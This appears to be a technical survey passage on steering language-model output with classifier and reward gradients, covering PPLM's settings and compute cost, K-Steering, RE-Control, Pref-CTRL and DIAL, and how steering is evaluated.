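log p(a | x) = log f(o₁, …, oₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₂)

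where f is the classifier and oₜ₊₂ is the vector that the language model produces after it has read the next token, xₜ₊₁.

The backward pass can't carry a useful gradient through the random draw that produces xₜ₊₁. A small edit to the history might raise the probability of "delicious" from 0.100 to 0.101, but the draw will nearly always return the same token as before. The draw's output stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

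Always taking the token that the classifier scores highest would make the text less varied and could make it degenerate. Two standard techniques keep the choice of token random. REINFORCE samples tokens and raises the probability of those that score well, and the Gumbel-Softmax trick replaces sampling with a smooth random approximation. The researchers rejected both because they would slow convergence, and each token gets at most ten updates.

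Their solution makes use of how a transformer reads its input. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and from then on it works only with vectors. It can process a vector that belongs to no token at all. PPLM therefore feeds it the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the steered probabilities:

ē = Σ p̃(v) · E(v)

Here E(v) is the embedding of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If "tasty" has probability 0.6 and "rotten" 0.4, the model receives 0.6 · E(tasty) + 0.4 · E(rotten). Its output for this blend is an estimate of oₜ₊₂. Every step from the history to the classifier's score is now differentiable, so the gradient can pass through. The blend is used only during the updates, and the software still draws a real token at the end. Ajwani and colleagues later used a similar mixture for their classifier that reads tokens.

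The estimate is biased because the score of an average generally differs from the average of the scores. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, with "tasty" at +1 and "rotten" at −1, and the probability of positive sentiment is σ(3e) for an embedding e. Let q be the probability of "tasty". The true average of the log-score rises with q at a constant rate of 3. The blended embedding is e = 2q − 1, and its log-score rises at a rate of 5.1 when q is 0.2, 3 when q is 0.5 and 0.85 when q is 0.8. The estimated gradient therefore has the right direction, but its size is wrong except at q = 0.5. Because there is only one dimension here, dividing the gradient by its length would remove this error completely.

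Normalisation can't correct a blend that points in the wrong direction. If the network scores embeddings near 0 highly and those near +1 and −1 poorly, an even mixture of "tasty" and "rotten" will score well even though both words score badly, and the updates would then improve a score higher than either token's. The blend approaches a real embedding as one token takes most of the probability, so the bias is smallest where the language model is almost certain of the next word, which is also where steering has the least effect.

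Even an unbiased version would look only one token ahead, whereas Bayes' rule calls for a judgement of the finished text.

### Keeping the text close to the original model

PPLM guards against text that fools the classifier by keeping its output close to the unsteered language model's, both when it computes the gradient and when it samples each token.

The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered probabilities p̃ have moved from the unsteered probabilities p:

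KL = Σ p̃(v) · log( p̃(v) / p(v) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree. It becomes large when steering favours tokens that have almost no probability in the original model. PPLM subtracts 0.01 times the divergence from the classifier's log-probability before it computes the gradient, so the full objective is

log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) − 0.01 · KL

A weight of 0.01 restrains steering only slightly. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and steering changes their probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The divergence is 0.585, so the penalty is 0.01 × 0.585, or about 0.006. A rise in the classifier's estimate from 50% to 50.3% offsets it. Even if steering raised a token's probability from one in a million to 90%, the penalty would be about 0.12, which a rise from 50% to about 56% would offset.

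The penalty has more influence once the classifier's estimate is close to 1, because the classifier's part of the gradient then shrinks, while the penalty's part doesn't necessarily. It has no effect on the first update of a passage, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Dathathri and colleagues report that a coefficient of 0.01 works well across tasks, but their main comparison only switches the gradient steps and the ranking on and off, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

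The other safeguard combines the two distributions after the updates are complete. It takes a weighted geometric mean:

p*(v) = p̃(v)^c · p(v)^(1−c) / β

The exponent c, which the researchers write as γ with the subscript gm, sets the weight of the steered distribution. The constant β makes the results add up to 1. With c = 0.9, the three tokens in the example come out as follows:

- 0.2^0.9 × 0.6^0.1 = 0.223
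- 0.3^0.9 × 0.3^0.1 = 0.300
- 0.5^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.426

These add up to 0.949, and dividing each by that sum gives about (0.235, 0.316, 0.449). Both distributions gave the middle token exactly 0.3, but it ends up higher because the geometric mean lowers the other two before the division.

| Exponent c | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
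| 0.8 | 0.273 | 0.329 | 0.398 |
| 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.316 | 0.449 |
| 0.95 | 0.217 | 0.308 | 0.474 |
| 1 (steered) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

The researchers found that values from 0.8 to 0.95 work well. In that range, the result is much closer to the steered distribution than to the original, and the third token is still the most likely.

The formula is easier to interpret when written as p(v) · (p̃(v)/p(v))^c / β. Like Bayes' rule, it multiplies the original probability by a factor for the attribute. Here that factor is the ratio of the token's steered probability to its original probability, and an exponent c below 1 weakens its effect.

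A geometric mean gives tokens that the original model almost rules out a lower probability than an ordinary average would. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to 0.5, and the steered and original probabilities have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.13 before rescaling. The token still has a real chance of being chosen, and the averaging doesn't affect the history, where the edits continue to accumulate. Finally, the researchers sampled only from the ten most likely tokens.

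### Ranking finished texts

The classifier can also rank finished texts, which doesn't require its gradient. PPLM can generate several texts from one opening, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one the classifier scores highest. This ranking takes only forward passes through the classifier, and it works equally well on text from an unsteered model.

The test for repetition uses three measures, Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3. These are the numbers of different single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three words in a text, each divided by the length of the text. A 60-word passage with 45 different words, 57 different pairs and 58 different triples scores 0.75, 0.95 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.89. Dathathri and colleagues discard texts with a mean below 0.85 when steering towards a topic and below 0.9 when steering towards a sentiment, so they would keep this passage in the first case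 and discard it in the second.

They generated texts in batches of ten. For topics, they kept the three highest-scoring texts from a single batch, and for sentiment, they kept the best text from each of three batches. Madotto and colleagues generated ten replies to each conversation and used the one with the best classifier score.

Ranking can only choose among texts the model has already generated. A batch of ten contains at least one text with the attribute 18% of the time if 2% of the model's texts have it, and 89% of the time if 20% do. Gradient steps complement ranking by raising the share of texts with the attribute. In the researchers' evaluation, ranking alone helped much more with sentiment than with topics, which are rarer in unsteered text. If the classifier wrongly gives a text the highest score, ranking selects that text.

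### Published settings

Dathathri and colleagues used the following values. Lowering a setting has the opposite effect to the one in the last column.

| Setting | Topic | Sentiment | Detoxification | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 | Stronger steering, slower writing |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Stronger steering, greater risk of broken text |
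| Normalising exponent γ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Longer steps for gradients shorter than 1, shorter steps for longer ones |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Updates stay closer to the original model |
| Fusion exponent c | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | More weight on the steered probabilities |
| Texts per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 | Better choice of text, more computing |
| Minimum mean Dist score | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | More repetitive texts discarded |

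Religion was an exception among the topics, with a fusion exponent of 0.8. The detoxification runs use a batch size of 1 and a threshold of 0, which turns ranking off, so any effect comes from the gradient steps. These runs follow the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards. For a two-class classifier with γ = 1, this gives the same step as following the gradient of "not toxic" upwards, apart from the KL penalty, because both gradients lie along the same line.

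Step size and the number of updates both control steering strength, but they are not interchangeable. With γ = 1, ten steps of 0.03 can move each layer's keys and values by at most 0.3 per token. A single step of 0.3 covers the same distance, but it relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. Ten small steps can adjust their direction because the gradient is recomputed at each one, but they take roughly ten times as long as the single large step.

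Increasing the step size changes the text gradually at first. In one demonstration, the researchers steered the opening "The potato" towards science and varied only the step size, α. At values up to 0.005, the passage was still an ordinary description of the plant and its uses. At 0.01 it cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and between 0.02 and 0.04 it was about studies and laboratories throughout. Above 0.04 the text broke down into repetition. These are single samples, so the thresholds are rough.

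Openings that have little to do with the target need stronger steering. For pairs such as "The pizza" and religion, Dathathri and colleagues raised the step size from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.03. When a large step size makes the text repetitive, they suggest either reducing it or stopping updates after the first 20 tokens. After the updates stop, the model continues from the text and the edited history, and in their examples the rest of the passage stayed on topic with much less repetition.

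Good settings also depend on how the model writes without steering. Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates together on DialoGPT and scored the replies for fluency and sentiment. DialoGPT tends to be positive, so small steps and few updates produced positive replies even when the target was negative. Negative replies required stronger steering, and a smaller range of settings made them both negative and fluent. Past a certain point, more steering in either direction made the replies less fluent. Two opposite attributes will therefore probably need separate tuning, even on the same model.

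### Computing cost

For each token, every update with a classifier needs two forward passes through the language model, one for the current token and one for the blended embedding, and then a backward pass through both. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, that is equivalent to four forward passes. Ten updates, the final steered pass and the unsteered pass bring the total to 42, so sentiment steering takes roughly 42 times as much computation as plain generation, which needs one pass per token. Topic steering with a word list doesn't need the blended embedding, so each update takes only two passes. With three updates and the same two additional passes, the total is 8, or roughly 8 times as much computation as plain generation. Generating ten texts and keeping only the top-ranked one multiplies either figure by ten.

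Measurements of how much PPLM slows generation vary widely. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared ways of making GPT-2's output less toxic. PPLM took 14 seconds per generation, 70 times as long as the 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured a slowdown of only 7.7 times.

| | Gehman and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
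|---|---|---|
| Model with PPLM | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Model without PPLM | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Large |
| Seconds per token with PPLM | about 0.7 | 0.330 |
| Seconds per token without PPLM | about 0.01 | 0.043 |
| Slowdown | 70 times | 7.7 times |

Most of the disagreement per token is in the plain model's speed, assuming that every text from Gehman and colleagues reached their limit of 20 tokens. Their plain model was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, about a third as many as the model they steered, and they sped it up further by processing many prompts at once. Xu and colleagues used the same 774-million-parameter model with and without steering. Without steering, it took around 12 hours to write 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens, or 0.043 seconds per token if the texts were written one after another. That is about four times as long per token as Gehman and colleagues'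 plain model took.

The remaining factor of about two comes from PPLM itself, which ran faster in the later study despite the larger model. Hardware may explain this, since Xu and colleagues used an Nvidia V100, a data-centre card, while Gehman and colleagues divided their generation between a workstation card and an older gaming card. The number of updates may matter even more. Gehman and colleagues made ten per token, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many they made. The later comparison is fairer because the model is the same on both sides, but its factor of 7.7 can't be tied to a particular steering strength. That factor is far below the rough count of 42 for ten updates, so Xu and colleagues may have used fewer, or fixed overheads may have slowed the plain model as well.

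Madotto and colleagues report a much longer time, 148.5 seconds per token on a single Nvidia 1080Ti, or about 50 minutes for a 20-token reply. Their per-token time is about 200 times that in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which used a language model of similar size and partly the same type of card. Generating ten candidate replies could account for a factor of ten. If the figure is really the time to generate all ten candidates at 20 tokens each, it comes to 0.74 seconds per token and agrees with the earlier study, but this is a guess.

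PPLM's slowness has limited how thoroughly researchers could test it. Gehman and colleagues tested the other methods on 100,000 prompts, generating 25 texts for each. At 14 seconds per text, doing the same with PPLM would have taken about 405 days on one GPU. They instead tested it on 10,000 prompts with 10 texts each, which still amounts to about 16 days.

Madotto and colleagues avoid computing gradients during conversation by running PPLM beforehand. They use it to write replies with the desired attribute, then train adapters on those replies. Adapters are small networks inserted after each layer of the language model, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The adapters for each attribute add less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, and the adapted model writes a token in 0.123 seconds with no gradient steps. However, each new attribute needs its own training run, and the user can no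 longer adjust the steering strength by changing α.

PPLM also requires access to the model's activations and a backward pass through the model. Xu and colleagues point out that this rules out GPT-3, which users could access only through an API that returned tokens and their probabilities. Their method uses a second model trained on toxic text to re-rank the ten most likely next tokens. It needs no backward pass and took 0.061 seconds per token.

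## Later ways of using a classifier's gradient

PPLM sends its gradient back through the whole language model, which accounts for most of the compute it uses. Ajwani and colleagues avoided this computation during text generation by using the gradient beforehand. Most later methods attach the classifier to the layer they edit, so the gradient passes only through the classifier. Steering then takes little compute, but with the simplest classifier it no longer differs from using a steering vector.

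### When the gradient is just a fixed vector

For the logistic classifier p = σ(z), with z = w · h + b, the gradient of log p with respect to the activations h is (1 − p) · w. This follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of log p = −log(1 + e^(−z)) with respect to z is 1 − p, and the gradient of z with respect to h is w. Only the factor 1 − p depends on the text, and dividing the gradient by its length removes it. This leaves a fixed steering vector in the direction of w, and further steps only add more of the same vector.

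The gradient's direction can depend on the text if the gradient passes back through layers of the language model, as in PPLM, or if the classifier is non-linear. A softmax classifier with three or more classes is mildly non-linear. The gradient of log pₖ is class k's weight vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weight vectors, and the probabilities vary from text to text. The gradient of the class's raw score, before the softmax, is the same vector for every text.

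With a linear classifier at the edited layer, then, everything depends on whether w is a good steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a series of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. Under ideal conditions, λ = 0 gives the best linear classifier. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ, the usual steering vector.

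In the earlier example of a misleading classifier, the class centres were 2 apart in the first dimension and 0.5 apart in the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 respectively. With λ = 0, the formula gives a direction whose cosine with Δμ is 0.25. Setting λ to the average variance, 2.005, gives (2/6.005, 0.5/2.015) before rescaling and raises the cosine to 0.92.

Sadeghi and Becker measured classification and steering along this series in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set each direction's strength to cause the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences, so that a direction wouldn't look effective simply because it disturbed the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for classification in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On sentiment, an intermediate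 direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used to compute the directions matched those used for steering.

They calculated these directions from the formula instead of training a logistic classifier, which can give a different direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Still, their result is good evidence against choosing a steering direction by classification accuracy alone. *RAPTOR* (2026), which uses a logistic classifier's weights as a steering vector, also lists stability under small changes in the data as a requirement separate from accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small negative result. None of seven ways of choosing or learning an edit, including a classifier's weight vector and the gradient of its score, consistently changed how often the model answered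 held-out questions correctly.

### K-Steering

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network. Its method, K-Steering, extends work by Kirch, Field and Casper, who used the gradients of non-linear two-class classifiers to jailbreak models. K-Steering uses one network for several attributes and can steer towards some and away from others.

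The network takes the activations of one layer, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each and returns one score per attribute. For ten attributes and Llama-3.2-3B, whose activations are 3,072 wide, it has about 855,000 parameters. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the gradient is constant within a region of activation space but differs between regions.

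Suppose an attribute appears as a large positive or large negative value of one activation, h₁. Two ReLUs can compute the score |h₁| as max(0, h₁) + max(0, −h₁). The score's gradient is +1 when h₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so steering pushes each text towards the nearer form of the attribute, which no single steering vector can do.

To steer, the software computes a loss L, which is the average score of the attributes to avoid minus the average score of the target attributes. It then updates the activations a:

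a ← a − α · γᵏ · ∇L

The exponent k is the number of steps already taken, and the decay rate γ makes each step multiplier smaller than the last. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their sum stays below 2 for any number of steps. Oozeer and colleagues use a single step in their main experiments.

They train the network on activations from the last position of a text but edit the activations at every position. They also average the scores over all positions, which they say makes the update reflect the whole sequence. But in the algorithm as written, the network scores each position separately, so the gradient at one position depends only on the activations there. Averaging only divides that gradient by the number of positions.

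A second version removes an attribute by reflection. It takes the gradient v of the unwanted attribute's score and reverses the part of the activation that lies along it:

a′ = a − 2 · (a · v)/(v · v) · v

For a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), a · v is 4 and v · v is 2, so a′ = (3, 1) − 4 · (1, 1) = (−1, −3). The length is unchanged, but a′ · v is now −4. Removing the component along v would instead have given (1, −1). Reflection needs one gradient and no strength setting. But it reverses the component along v whatever its sign, so an activation that starts at (−3, −1) moves to (1, 3), which is further in the direction that raises the unwanted score.

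#### Finding the strength

Oozeer and colleagues search for the largest step size α that leaves the text coherent. They run a separate search for each combination of attributes, typically between 0.1 and 1,024. At each trial value, the steered model writes 20 texts, and GPT-4o-mini rates their coherence from 0 to 100. If more than one text scores below a threshold, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Twelve rounds narrow a range of 1,024 to 0.25.

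This procedure assumes that coherence only gets worse as α increases. It also permits fairly poor writing, since the thresholds are between 30 and 60, and the judge's instructions describe text that scores 50 as confused and rambling. The results below therefore come from models close to the point where their text becomes incoherent.

#### Results on three models

The researchers built two question sets with GPT-4o-mini. ToneBank has 1,184 questions to answer in tones such as expert, casual or empathetic, and DebateMix has 978 debate questions to answer in ten rhetorical styles. They steered Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-7B on both sets and Mistral-7B on ToneBank only.

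They compared K-Steering with average-difference steering vectors made from 100 pairs of texts, and with Deep Causal Transcoding, which finds 256 steering vectors without labels. For several attributes at once, both rivals average the vectors for the individual attributes. A separate classifier on the model's last layer measured how much steering raised the probability of the targets. Averaged over the five combinations of model and question set, the increases were as follows:

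| Target attributes | Average-difference vector | Deep Causal Transcoding | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering had the highest score in 13 of the 15 comparisons and tied in another. It lost on Mistral with two tones, where it raised the probability by 0.09 and the average-difference vector raised it by 0.12. Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless write that their method won or tied in every comparison.

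Much of the fall from one attribute to three occurs because the classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so that part isn't evidence that combinations are hard. With six tones, the average probability over all possible targets starts at 1/6, and three targets can't average more than 1/3. The largest possible gain is therefore 0.83 for one tone but only 0.17 for three.

K-Steering's loss averages the target scores, so a single step follows the average of their gradients. Its advantage with several attributes is therefore also not due to avoiding averages. The method differs in that its network computes those gradients afresh from the current activations.

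To check the classifier, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly the texts showed the target attributes. For each model, question set and number of targets, they chose the combination on which the classifier's scores for K-Steering and the average-difference vector differed most. GPT-4o-mini's ratings favored the same method as the classifier's scores in 10 of the 15 cases, though these should have been the easiest. Random choices would agree at least that often about 15% of the time. Agreement was 4 out of 5 with one target, 4 out of 5 with two and 2 out of 5 with three.

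On single debate styles with Llama, the classifier measured an average gain of 0.56 for K-Steering and 0.02 for the average-difference vector. But on the style with the largest gap, the judge scored them 0.37 and 0.38. The change that the classifier detected in the activations was apparently not visible in the text.

The advantage also disappeared when the researchers steered every layer at once and used a judge that combined strength, success rate and coherence. Across six pairs of debate styles, K-Steering won two, lost two and tied two. Taking up to ten steps helped when the steps were small but made the text incoherent when they were large. The best multi-step scores were about the same as the best single-step scores. The right step size varied by layer, from 0.7 at layer 4 of Llama to 25 at layer 27.

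Reflection did better than the equivalent operation with an average-difference vector on 6 of 10 debate styles. On the six tones it tied once and lost five times. Most of those losses were small, but for the expert tone the scores were 0.43 and 0.70.

K-Steering did no measurable harm on 171 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Average accuracy was the same with and without K-Steering, at 57.9% for OLMo and 57.3% for Llama, while the average-difference vectors lowered Llama's accuracy to as little as 52.8%. The score was unchanged in all six settings, which may also mean that K-Steering had little effect on this kind of question.

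The method adds little computation because it doesn't require a backward pass through the language model. On Llama-3.2-3B, ten steps at one layer take about 17 million multiplications per token, about half a percent of the model's own computation. Steering all 28 layers this way would raise that to about 15%.

### RE-Control and the value of an unfinished text

K-Steering still applies a classifier of finished texts to unfinished ones. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, train a network for unfinished texts instead. Their method, RE-Control, also has a broader target than PPLM. It steers towards whatever scores highly on a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of responses to predict which response people will prefer. PPLM and similar methods mostly control a specific attribute such as sentiment or topic, as *Inference-time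 Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) points out.

The central component is a value function, V, which takes the output vector of the language model's last layer and predicts the average reward the finished response will receive. If half of the possible continuations end with a reward of 2 and half with a reward of −4, the correct value is −1. Bayes' rule requires the same kind of average over everything the model might still write, so V is a learned approximation of what PPLM's classifier leaves out.

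To train V, the researchers sample several responses to each prompt from the unsteered model and score them with the reward model. V's target is the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, V's own estimate one token later. Information about the reward therefore gradually passes back to the beginning of the response. A network with two or three layers is enough.

During writing, the software starts with an edit u = 0 and repeats

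u ← u + α · ∇V(s + u)

where s is the last layer's output vector. It then computes the next token's probabilities from s + u. Small steps and a limited number of them keep the edit small. Since the edit comes after the last layer, it changes neither the keys and values nor anything else in the history. It can affect later text only through the token that the model chooses.

V also predicts what happens when the unsteered model continues the text. Once steering changes later tokens, the prediction no longer strictly applies, and its error probably grows with the steering strength.

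The network is small, but training it takes a lot of data. Kong and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses with 161,000 training samples. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports that 349,000 prompts are required for SHP, a dataset from Reddit. The reward model must also be trained, and in the HH-RLHF experiments it is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model.

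GPT-4 compared the steered responses with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna were as follows:

| Method | Win rate | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6% | 0.60 |
| Fixed edit | 64.3% | 0.65 |
| Prompting | 66.0% | 0.69 |
| Reweighting tokens with a learned scorer of partial texts | 74.6% | 32.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 0.85 |
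| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3% | 0.93 |

RE-Control took 1.4 times as long as the plain model. On Falcon-7B, it raised the win rate from 42.3% to 58.0% and took 2.9 times as long. Its gain over a fixed edit was 11 points on Vicuna and 5 on Falcon, which are the most relevant figures for choosing between gradients and vectors.

Kanai and colleagues, who propose a rival method, reported much weaker results for RE-Control. They compared it with best-of-1,024 sampling, which generates 1,024 responses without steering and keeps the one with the highest reward. RE-Control's average reward was lower in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, by between 1.35 and 6.90 points. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B on SHP, where RE-Control averaged −9.28 under one of the reward models, against −2.38 for best-of-1,024. RE-Control uses far less computation because it generates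 only one response, but the comparison shows that steering with the gradient of an estimated reward can fall well short of simple selection.

### Pref-CTRL

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep RE-Control's procedure for editing activations and change the training of its value function. RE-Control learns from the score of each response separately, although datasets such as HH-RLHF consist of pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Pref-CTRL adds a term to the training loss that uses these pairs:

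−log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

This term is 0.69 if both responses get the same value, 0.13 if the preferred one is 2 points higher and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. Another term penalises the squared difference between the values of the model's own finished response and the preferred response, to keep them from drifting too far apart. Without it, the new method sometimes did worse than RE-Control. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the win rate according to one judge fell from 85.4% to 82.5%.

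Three language models judged 1,000 responses for each of two datasets and two steered models. The win rate rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of about half a point. The largest gain was for Vicuna on SHP with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, from 66.8% to 73.5%. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rate in the same experiment rose from 53.5% to 53.7%.

Ashrafi and colleagues mark some gains of only 0.2 points as statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts, a gain of that size is a net difference of two responses, which a paired test would not normally distinguish from chance. The gains are more consistent on data the value function had not seen, at about 2 points in each of six comparisons.

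Other methods remain competitive with Pref-CTRL. Direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes the language model on the same kind of pairs, had a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Conditional activation steering adds a steering vector only when the input meets a learned condition. In a test on HH-RLHF, two of the three judges rated this method slightly above Pref-CTRL and the third rated it 4.4 points below.

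Pref-CTRL takes 100 gradient steps per token to increase the value function's estimate. The reward model's scores for the responses were highest at this number and fell with more steps.

Limiting the number and length of steps is a crude way to keep the edit harmless, because two edits of equal length can have very different effects on the next token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the edit's effect on the next token's probabilities. The penalty is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' output scores, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising every score by 0.5 gives a penalty of zero, since the probabilities stay the same. Raising only the last score by 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.011. For small edits, the penalty approximates the KL divergence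 that PPLM uses. The method optimises the edits for each prompt by having the model write many responses and scoring them, rather than training a value function, so the model has to generate far more text than with RE-Control.

### DIAL

*DIAL* (2026), the newest of these methods, returns to a linear classifier but generates a different one for every token. A small network, called an adapter, takes an instruction such as "Keep it short" and controls how closely the language model follows it. At each token, the adapter combines the current activation with the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations, then outputs a unit vector u and a threshold τ.

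Together, these define a linear classifier that accepts an activation h if u · h is at least τ. If h falls short, the software moves it the smallest distance that takes it to the boundary:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u · h) · u

For example, if h = (1, 2), u = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, then u · h = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below the threshold. The edit adds 0.8 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) to h, giving (1.48, 2.64). The new score is 0.888 + 2.112 = 3, exactly at the threshold. If τ had been 2, the activation would already have been above the threshold and would not have changed.

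The direction is still the gradient of the classifier's score, since the gradient of u · h is u. But because the score is linear, the software can calculate the required distance directly, without a step size, repeated updates or a backward pass. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, including those already past the threshold.

The projection lengthened the activation in this example from 2.24 to 3.03. DIAL can scale it back, and the adapter sets how much at each token. Restoring the original length gives (1.09, 1.95), with a score of 2.22. The starting score was 2.2, so the rescaling has undone nearly all of the movement towards the boundary. No activation of length 2.24 could reach a score of 3, because its score can't exceed its length. Removing only half of the added length gives a score of 2.61.

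The adapter never learns from texts labelled for an attribute. It learns by imitating the language model with the instruction in its prompt. For an adherence level α, the training target is

p(token) ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

where the two probabilities come from the same model without and with the instruction. Suppose the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 in a vocabulary of two tokens. The target is then 0.21 at α = 0.5, 0.4 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 2. During training, the steered model writes responses at levels between 0.5 and 2, and the adapter learns to bring its next-token probabilities close to these targets.

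This training requires instructions and user requests but no example responses. The researchers used either 14,880 concept descriptions or a broader collection of 98,625 instructions. For Gemma-2-9B, the adapter has 20.6 million parameters, and training it on the concept descriptions took about four hours on one H200 GPU. The adapter can follow instructions that were not in the training data, whereas PPLM and K-Steering need labelled examples and new training for each new attribute.

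On AxBench, a test of steering towards concepts, DIAL scored 1.06 at α = 2 for one set of concepts and 1.04 for another. The score combines expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and has a maximum of 2. Putting the instruction in the prompt scored 1.05 and 1.06 on the same two sets, and combining DIAL with the prompt scored 1.20 and 1.22. An average-difference steering vector scored 0.32 on the first set. DIAL's practical advantage over a prompt is that α can be adjusted. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 steadily increased the score for expressing the concept from 0.20 to 1.42.

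DIAL does much worse when an instruction sets an exact requirement. On 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a format or word count, Gemma met all the requirements 53.8% of the time with DIAL at α = 2, compared with 72.8% with the instruction in the prompt. High values of α can also make the text less coherent.

### How the methods compare

These methods all save computation by giving up an advantage of PPLM. PPLM's gradient accounts for how later layers will process an edit. K-Steering's gradient guarantees only that a small edit will raise the score at the layer the classifier reads, and later layers may weaken or reverse the effect. RE-Control avoids this problem by editing the last layer's output, but it can't change how the model interprets the earlier text. DIAL edits a middle layer without computing a gradient through the later ones, but its adapter was trained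 with gradients through those layers, so it could learn which edits change the output.

The parameter counts below for K-Steering cover its smallest and largest networks with ten attributes, and PPLM's is for two classes on GPT-2 medium.

| Method | Where it edits | Size of classifier | Training data | Backward pass while writing | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Keys and values in all layers | 2,050 parameters, or a word list | Labelled texts, or none for a word list | Through the classifier and language model | About 42 times plain generation with ten updates |
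| K-Steering | Activations of one or more layers | 0.86 to 1.1 million parameters | Answers in prompted styles, from sets of 978 and 1,184 questions | Through the classifier only | About 0.5% more computation for ten steps at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B |
| RE-Control | Output vector of the last layer | Two or three network layers | Scored responses, from datasets of 161,000 samples or 349,000 prompts | Through the value function only | 1.4 to 2.9 times plain generation |
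| Pref-CTRL | Output vector of the last layer | Three network layers | Scored responses plus human preference pairs | Through the value function only | 100 forward and backward passes through the value function |
| DIAL | Activations of one layer | 20.6 million parameters for the adapter that generates it | 14,880 or 98,625 instructions, with no labelled responses | None | About the same delay per token, with 1% to 4% lower throughput |

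## Measuring how well the steering works

An evaluation of steering has to report how often the attribute is present, how fluent the texts are, how much they vary and how much computation they took, all for the same texts at the same settings. If the model is answering a request, the evaluation also has to report how relevant the answer is. All of these are needed because it is easy to improve one measure by sacrificing another. A larger step size, for example, strengthens the attribute but makes the text less fluent. A model that repeats one good sentence does well on both attribute and fluency but has no variety. With enough computation to generate a thousand drafts, one can often pick out a good one without steering.

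The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A second language model, q, computes it from the probabilities it gives to the text's tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 40 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, but so does text that keeps repeating itself. The measure also favours text from models related to q. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) compared PPLM with a new method that repeatedly replaces single words with suggestions from the language model BERT and accepts or rejects each change according to a combined score. On 20-token texts, PPLM had a median perplexity of 61 under a larger GPT-2, and the new method had 167, but a fluency score from BERT favoured the new method. Human raters also preferred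 the new method's texts 63% of the time at this length, although they slightly preferred PPLM's at 50 tokens.

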